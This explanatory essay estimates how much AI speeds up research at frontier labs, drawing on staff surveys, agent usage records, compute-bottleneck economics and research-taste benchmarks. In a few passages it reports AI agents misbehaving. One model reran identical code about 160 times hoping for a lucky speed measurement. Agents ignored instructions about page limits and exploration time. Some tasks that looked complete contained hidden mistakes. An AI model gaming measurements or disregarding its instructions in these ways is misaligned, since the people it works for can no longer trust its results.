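The highest widely quoted estimate comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. (A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic asked technical staff how much the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean, which dampens the effect of a few very large answers, was about 4x. According to METR, Anthropic polled 130 people on its Slack.

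The figure is hard to use because the system card doesn't give the wording of the question. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains how much the wording matters. By Redwood's measure, a true fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. Saying that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI is a much weaker claim. So is saying that AI is worth as much as quadrupling the number of staff, because four people usually can't do in a week what one person does in four weeks.

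The Redwood post gives a guess of about 1.55 for the uplift on the strict definition, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Its author thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. The uplift figures are educated guesses stated with low confidence, but they at least estimate a defined quantity.

METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys have their present tasks in mind. If so, the figure of 4 is a speed estimate, comparable to the 3 in METR's survey. Scaling it by the ratio of value to speed in METR's survey gives an uplift in value of 1.9 to 2.7, before any discount for overconfidence.

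In May 2026, METR also criticized Anthropic for relying on its staff's answers. It reviewed the automated R&D section of the company's February risk report, which used a staff survey about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing made it hard for people to give calibrated answers. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. The Mythos poll had a larger sample but did not resolve METR's other complaints.

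Such answers can be unreliable. In a separate survey of 18 staff on Mythos Preview, one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if someone discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

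### Counting what agents do

OpenAI has published records of its agents' activity, which don't depend on anyone's memory. Its September 2026 report counts *agent-workdays*, each equal to eight hours of running time by one agent. Before June, agents across the research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work.

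The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) misreads this as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. An agent-workday measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving a problem. The Mythos system card reports, for example, that when the model was asked to make some code run faster, it ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

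By October, agent use had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For someone who works five days a week, that comes to about eight per working day. The median researcher's usage would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

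Success rates are more informative than running time. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share reached 46%. The rates vary a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 35% of attempts to launch a training run, and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that they handled 72% of technical questions but only 29% of jobs that involved building environments for training and testing models.

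In the September report, more than half of agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. A one-line correction and an hour of debugging both count as interventions.

How much time these rates save a researcher depends on how long supervision takes, which OpenAI hasn't published. If supervision takes 30% of the time a task would take by hand, the earlier formula implies that delegating everything would have made work take 7% longer at March's success rate of 23% for two-to-four-hour tasks. At October's rate of 46%, it would save 16% of the time, a task speedup of 1.19. If supervision takes only 10%, the speedup rises from 1.15 in March to 1.56 in October. Real gains should be somewhat larger, because researchers can choose what to delegate and failed attempts often produce something useful. Still, doubling the success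 rate may speed up work only modestly.

OpenAI cautions that it used an AI classifier to judge whether the tasks in the September report had succeeded, and that it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved, so the rise in success rates may not come only from better models. Delegating more routine work would inflate the trend, while delegating harder work of the same length would hide some of the improvement. TechRadar also reports that tasks which look complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. Researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then.

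The November report's most useful number for estimating uplift comes from a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are as productive as 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of 1.67 people. The headcount question has an advantage over the Mythos poll because respondents had to weigh the benefit of agents against the concrete loss of colleagues. But they didn't actually have to lose anyone, and a team can probably manage without some of its members more easily for three months than for three years.

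On these figures, eight agent-workdays a day add about two thirds of a person, so each adds roughly 40 minutes of human work. This is a rough average over very different jobs, and it combines a median opinion with usage records, but it shows why the number of running agents is a poor guide to uplift.

Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. This is weaker evidence of a larger gain than it may seem. An engineer for every researcher would double the staff, but an assistant takes time to brief and manage, and is worth less to a researcher than a second copy of the researcher would be. Researchers may also prefer the model partly because it can work at any hour on many tasks at once.

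In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to measure the share of the company's R&D that AI carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other work records and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude had reached that level for 26% of the work by August, up from about 1% in March. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

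Chan and colleagues describe the 26% as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level supervision. That description is slightly stronger than Anthropic's definition, under which people may still do part of the task. The index is a prototype with no agreed method. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also mentions Anthropic's concern about using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

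Even knowing the exact share would not tell us the uplift. If the 26% took people no time and AI helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would give an uplift of 1.35. If AI also made the work on which it collaborates 1.5 times faster, the uplift would be about 1.9. Both calculations assume that the work of August 2026 was the same as the work people did before AI, but some of what Claude leads is work that Anthropic would not otherwise have bothered to do.

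### What range the evidence supports

The table puts the results in a common form so that they are easier to compare. A factor of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and the ranges for the trials are confidence intervals.

| Source | Period | What the factor describes | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, trial | Early 2025 | Speed on tasks chosen in advance | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| METR, trial, returning developers | Late 2025 | Same, probably too low | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
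| METR, trial, new developers | Late 2025 | Same, probably too low | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
| METR, survey | March 2026 | Self-reported value | 1.4–2 |
| METR, survey | March 2026 | Self-reported speed | 3 |
| Anthropic, staff poll | April 2026 | Self-reported productivity, wording unknown | About 4 |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | One analyst's guess for Anthropic | 1.55 |
| Kwa | Mid-2026 | Inferred from the eightfold rise in code | About 2.5 |
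| OpenAI, staff survey | Autumn 2026 | Headcount staff would trade for agents | 1.67 |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The two largest estimates are answers to questions about speed or about an undefined "productivity", and people can answer such questions honestly while producing much less than three or four times the value they would without AI. Excluding those two, the estimates for 2026 range from 1.4 to 2.5 times.

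Timing explains part of the remaining difference. The trials tested 2025 tools, from before agents could finish many tasks of several hours, on open-source developers working on code they knew well. A 19% slowdown in early 2025 and an uplift of 1.67 at OpenAI in autumn 2026 could therefore both be correct. The trials cast doubt on the later estimates mainly because they showed that people can misjudge how AI affects their productivity. Every 2026 figure in the table except Kwa's depends on someone's opinion, and Kwa's depends on an assumption about the value of the extra code.

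The uplift for researchers at the leading AI companies in 2026 seems to be about 1.3 to 2.5, and I think it is more likely to be below 2 than above. The low end assumes that staff still overrate their tools, though by less than in 2025. The high end assumes either that most of the new code is useful or that the Mythos poll needs no correction beyond converting speed to value. The uplift probably rose by late 2026, since OpenAI's agents were completing far more tasks in October than in March.

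Better evidence exists inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on some of it, much of which remains secret. Companies could also collect much more at little expense. METR recommends that they ask managers, who see a whole team's results, instead of individuals about themselves. It also suggests making the trade-off question real for some respondents by taking away their AI for a month.

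## Would a shortage of computing power cancel the gain?

Researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make twice as much progress, because testing most of their ideas takes computing power. Experiments and other development work take up most of the computing power AI companies use for R&D. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only about 10% of that paid for the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The other 90% went to experiments, the production of training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

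The $5 billion comes partly from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took 23% and 12% of spending on R&D compute. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Companies evidently value experiments highly, but their spending doesn't show how much faster research would go if they had more labour and the same chips.

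### More labour with the same chips

The constant-elasticity function that described coding and other work also applies to labour and experiment compute. One thing is different. A researcher can move hours from coding to planning but can't turn hours into chips. If the two inputs have equal weight and compute stays fixed, multiplying labour by L multiplies research by

F = (½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ−1))

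where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of L.

| Elasticity σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

The value of σ hardly matters when research labour doubles, but with a hundred times the labour, research could go twice as fast or thirty times as fast depending on σ. The evidence in 2026 pointed to a researcher uplift of about 1.3 to 2.5 times, which corresponds to a research speedup of 1.13 to 1.67 times under the formula. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the uplift. The dispute over σ therefore mainly concerns what happens when AI does most of the research.

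The research speedup compares research with AI's help and research without it at the same date. "Fixed compute" means that a company would have roughly the same chips in both cases, even if it keeps buying more over time. OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

For today's uplift, the weights matter more than σ, and equal weights are only a convenient assumption. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how strongly research responds to it. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of one third, doubling it speeds up research by a factor of 1.20 to 1.30,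 compared with 1.33 to 1.46 under equal weights. With σ at 1, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10.

OpenAI's autumn survey offers a rough check. Staff said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep their coding agents. If those two losses would be equally damaging and σ is 1, labour has a weight of about 0.41, and the agents raise research output by about 23%. That is much less than the researcher uplift of 1.67 implied by the headcount answer, because adding labour alone raises output less than adding labour and chips together. This is weak evidence because it relies on the median answers to two hypothetical questions, although the respondents do compete for chips every day.

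AI labour also uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That share presumably started very small, but if it keeps growing, agents will take computing power away from the experiments they are supposed to speed up.

### The attempt to measure the trade-off

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. It used data on wages, headcount, computing prices and training compute for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

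Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. Over the decade, computation became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and the first estimate of σ is 2.58. If that estimate is right, compute and labour are good substitutes, and plentiful AI labour could speed up research a great deal without more chips.

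The second version replaces raw computation with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its newest AI models. Chips became cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

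So the result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the newest models. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least a hundredth as much computation as the newest model. If the next model uses four times as much computation, the experiment must too, and a company with four times the chips can run no more experiments than before. If experiments of the old size are still informative, the same company can run four times as many.

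The data can't show which of these two estimates is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, assuming the wrong one doesn't affect the estimates, because the ratio drops out of the calculation. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. Assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, so the second estimate has no variation in the input it is about.

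Both results mostly hold up when Whitfill and Wu leave out some years or use only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when they calculate computing prices differently, the first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, although it is on the other side of 1, where research has a ceiling. (At 0.89 with equal weights, the ceiling is around 300 times the current speed, so it would hardly matter for a long while.)

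Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which AI companies would randomly give some teams more labour and others more compute for experiments. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Getting more from each experiment

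Economists have estimated σ for other industries, and one study of American manufacturing put it at 0.7 between labour and capital. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, calculates that a value around 0.7 would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a company had. But Forethought doubts that manufacturing is a good guide to AI research. The ratio of workers to machines in such studies typically varies by a factor of about two, so applying the result to a hundredfold increase is a huge extrapolation. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And estimates over longer periods, when firms have had time to reorganise, tend to be higher.

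A laboratory can also get more from its chips in ways that a factory can't with its machines. Researchers can test an idea on a smaller model, check the code for bugs before a run starts, or design one experiment to answer a question that would otherwise take three. They can also stop failing runs early. If 80% of experiments fail, and an AI agent that monitors them around the clock stops each failure a quarter of the way through, the average experiment uses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% of its planned computation, so the same chips can run 2.5 times as many experiments. Researchers already stop many bad runs, so the real saving would be smaller.

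Some improvements need few experiments. Better prompts and better software for letting a model use tools, for example, can make an existing model more useful with little computation. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. That gain disappears if experiments have to match the capability of the newest models, because the company will use the better algorithms to train those models too.

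Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.83 means a ceiling of about 30 times the present speed, and a σ of 1 means no ceiling. Forethought bases its judgement about σ largely on the view that a ceiling below ten times the present speed is implausible, because unlimited researchers could do so much to save compute. It acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling instead.

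Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five current or former employees of leading AI companies thought in March 2024. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. Computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. Most expected the main constraint to be the time experiments take to run. Forethought summarises their guesses as progress 2 to 20 times faster. The table shows their individual answers converted into speedups. Its middle three columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

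| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.5–3 |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | Less than from removing bugs | More than from removing bugs | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "Massively" faster | 2.5–10 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.10–1.15 | 1.15–1.20 | 3–10 |

The last column shows ranges because most of the researchers gave different answers for different amounts of progress. Researcher 4, for example, thought three years' worth of progress would take under four months but ten years' worth would take three or four years, presumably because the easy savings would run out. Researcher 5 expected very little from better experiments but still thought progress would be 3 to 10 times faster, so most of that gain would have to come from other sources.

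With equal weights, 900 times the labour would make research 30 times faster if σ were 1. Speedups of 2 to 20 times correspond to values of σ between about 0.5 and 0.93. The comparison is rough because the researchers were guessing about AI progress as a whole, not just algorithms. Still, none of their answers implies that a shortage of compute would cancel the gain.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks, and Forethought thinks these five best represent researchers who already expect fast progress. They also answered before coding agents were in wide use. Their explanations are more useful than their numbers. They said bugs waste little time in large experiments because teams usually run a small version first. For small experiments, the main constraint is often the time it takes to write the code. Today's coding agents should therefore help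 most with small experiments, and how much that matters depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments have misled researchers before. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. In 2022, DeepMind showed that developers should use more data than those rules recommended. The two sets of rules give similar advice at the model sizes OpenAI tested but diverge for larger models. One of Forethought's interviewees gave another example. Training a model on human ratings of its answers worked for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tried it only on small models could have abandoned it.

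*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much past improvements depended on scale. An earlier study had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation a language model needs for a given performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100.

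Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers. A better balance of model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and all other changes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, or nearly twelve doublings. About ten of those doublings come from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale.

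If this is right, much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from one very good idea that became more valuable as training budgets grew, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. On these figures, efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.1 a year at the largest scale but only about 1.5 a year for small models. A company whose training compute stopped growing would then lose part of its usual algorithmic progress, even if it had many more researchers.

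The result also weakens an argument Forethought makes against the compute limit. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world's chips could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if such experiments were essential. But if larger budgets were making old ideas more valuable, measured progress could have stayed fast while researchers found fewer new ones.

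Scale could also make good ideas harder to find. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods perform worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones, so small experiments would miss them. The Transformer, however, already had a nearly eightfold advantage in their easiest comparison, so a small test would have identified it as an improvement, though not shown how valuable it would become. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that more research could improve those extrapolations. AI labour could help with that research.

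The evidence that some gains depend on scale is fairly good, since Gundlach and colleagues measured the widening gap between the two designs directly. The evidence for how much those gains contributed is weaker. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the 352-fold figure comes from extending a line to training runs that use many thousands of times more computing power. A slightly different slope would change that figure greatly. The study also stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether later improvements depend on scale in the same way.

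### Data and the length of training runs

Even with enough chips for experiments, a shortage of data could hold back some abilities more than others. Data are least likely to limit AI research itself, because an agent can change a piece of code, run it, see whether the result improved and learn from each attempt. Chan and colleagues contrast this with fields such as biology, where results come from slower, noisier or more expensive physical tests. One of Forethought's interviewees made the same point about robotics and the control of fusion reactors, and concluded that abundant AI labour might be best used to design laboratories that return results faster.

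Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress on the narrow abilities could accelerate while progress on the broad ones does not. In that case, a shortage of data would only slightly delay an AI that automates AI research, but would delay one that can do every job much more.

The growth of internet text is reasonably well documented, but researchers disagree about how much it matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite some who expect a lack of high-quality data to hold back progress, and others who argue that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data. Another of Forethought's interviewees suggested that large groups of AI workers could produce better training data than the internet provides. Success in mathematics and coding makes that plausible,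 but there is much less evidence for other kinds of work.

A final training run also takes time, however many researchers a company has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's run for GPT-4.5, a model released in early 2025, lasted between 90 and 165 days. If a company spends nine months preparing a model and three months training it, and AI makes the preparation three times faster, the cycle shrinks from twelve months to six, so the company releases models only twice as often. If preparation took no time, it would release them four times as often.

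The limit is looser than this example suggests. Companies prepare the next model while the current one is training, and they can keep improving a finished model with further training that takes much less time. They can also shorten a training run from three months to six weeks, which halves the computation if the chips are the same. Training compute has grown by a factor of four or five a year since 2010, so that loss equals only five or six months' growth. Better algorithms could make up some of it.

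The length of recent training runs is known fairly well, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much it slows progress or how much the workarounds can help. Training time matters more to a forecast when the milestone is close. A five-month run makes little difference to a date ten years away. But if a milestone depends on a model that has just begun such a run, faster research can't bring it forward much unless researchers find a way to reach it with an existing model.

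## Can AI supply research judgement as well as labour?

A company with a fixed number of chips can still speed up its research by choosing better experiments. *Research taste* is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing and at interpreting their results. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it in language models, distinguishes choosing a problem from choosing the experiments to solve it. At AI companies, people still choose the problems. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment of four leading developers that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

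If that continues, human judgement will limit the speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose that setting directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly. Each researcher can then steer 20 times as much work, but no more. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work, and argues on that basis that AI would greatly speed up research even if Claude never acquired good taste. But this reasoning counts only labour. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and σ is 1, 20 times the labour makes research only about 4.5 times faster. The 5% may also be too low, because researchers make some of their decisions while coding.

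AI with good judgement would loosen the limit that compute places on research, which extra labour can't do by itself. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach a result gains as much as one who has twice the chips. If better judgement halved the experiments needed, the ceiling on research speed when σ is 0.5 would rise from twice the present speed to four times.

### Experiments with a clear score

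The most direct measurement is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight AI research tasks. Each task consists of a problem and a numerical score to improve. The tasks are secret so that models can't train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they didn't use. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score measures how well a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text.

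The model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results, which separates judgement from programming skill. A second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts directed the same coding agent under the same limits and designed their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

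The *compute multiplier* compares the chip time an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (interval 3.1 to 8.8). Before then, it doubled with every 15.7 points. The doubling time fell from 14 months to 3.

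Models still read results less carefully than the best experts. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

### Does the rate carry over to frontier research?

Jaffe and Sherburn explore what their result would mean for forecasts by assuming that AI's experimental judgement improves as fast per ECI point in frontier research as it does on their tasks. They describe the results as naive extrapolations. The assumption concerns only the rate of improvement. It would hold even if a model's judgement were always worth half as much in a real laboratory as in TasteVal, because that value would still double at the same rate.

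One of their experiments gives the assumption some support. On four tasks they hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress, as researchers often do. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model's multiplier was eight times higher with the scoring method visible and about nine times higher with it hidden, so hiding it did not slow the apparent improvement. But this compares only two models on four tasks, and neither drop is statistically significant. The models also still had a single fixed target, though they couldn't see it.

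Relative to the experts' scores, final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, the final score tripled while the compute multiplier rose 19-fold.

The two measures can diverge because progress on a task slows down over time. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to the final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 hours on the last 5%. A model that takes 40 hours to get 95% of the way has a multiplier of 0.5, because the expert got there in half the time. A model that reaches the final score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1, so improving the score by about 5% doubles the multiplier. The multiplier is still more useful for a forecast, since experiments use up a company's chip time. But how fast it grows depends on how quickly easy gains run out on each task, and they may run out more slowly or more quickly in frontier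 research than in these eight tasks.

Taste also includes predicting how an experiment will turn out, since a researcher who can predict the result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models predict the results of 1,173 experiments. Since GPT-4 Turbo, models have closed half the gap between a simple guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the present trend continued, they would close 90% of it by October 2030, which is much slower than a doubling every three months might suggest.

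The tasks also don't seem to require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component missing from the published literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions. So the finding doesn't show that models are less inventive than people, but it does mean that TasteVal can't measure how fast AI is improving at research where existing methods aren't enough.

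TasteVal also differs from AI companies' research in scale. Each attempt uses one chip and runs one experiment at a time, and scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes. AI companies run many large experiments at once, and some methods help only in large models. This difference could bias the estimate in either direction. Jaffe and Sherburn think models are probably improving faster at using many chips in parallel, because a company with many chips can try more ideas in each round.

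So one doubling per 4.6 points is a reasonable guess for small experiments with a clear goal. It is much less certain for expensive experiments, and TasteVal doesn't measure skill at choosing problems.

### Choosing the next step and the next project

Anthropic has compared Claude with its own researchers on real work. It took coding sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the solution. Several Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the AI's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It judged the AI's proposal better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview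 (April 2026).

This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The moments were selected because someone went the wrong way, so almost any other direction had a good chance of looking better. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those. A model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% of the time otherwise would beat the researcher on most decisions only if detours made up more than two thirds of them.

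The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. But the sampling error on each figure is about eight points either way, the judge belongs to the same family as the models, and nobody tested whether the suggested steps worked. Claude could still be useful without having better judgement overall, because a researcher who asks for a second opinion and recognises a good one will avoid some detours.

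Recognising a good idea seems to be harder for AI than producing one. Kanke gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them for small follow-up experiments, five at a time, ranked from most to least promising. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results, rating 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. But Kanke found no evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was better than the one it wrote down first.

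When experiments are this small (each had at most 45 minutes on one chip), a company can run them all and keep the half that prove worthwhile. It can't do that with experiments that occupy thousands of chips for a week. More agents won't necessarily bring more variety. For one of the papers, the four larger models each worked once as a single researcher and once as a team, and the first experiment they wrote down was the same in all eight attempts.

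In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models choose between whole projects. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5, which was about level with the human experts in TasteVal, did little better than chance. If these results are right, models can get much better at running experiments without getting much better at choosing projects.

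The test is small, however, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that in *TASTE*, the researchers could discuss their disagreements and revise their answers, but the models could not. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the preferred project in a pair may not have been the better one.

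### Whole projects without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on complete projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model have changed. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper.

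For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and further credits for chips. A researcher from each original team then graded the resulting paper as a conference reviewer would. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the two papers scored 2 and 1.

The agents were good engineers. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Their opening ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents failed when those ideas ran into problems. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that type could work. Both ignored instructions about page limits and exploration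 time, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents also had plenty of warning. An AI reviewer set up by Kirgis and colleagues never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The rejections therefore aren't good evidence that AI can already recognise good research and only needs to learn to act on that judgement.

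Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool to check whether the software around the model was to blame. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found more realistic data but again made no original contribution.

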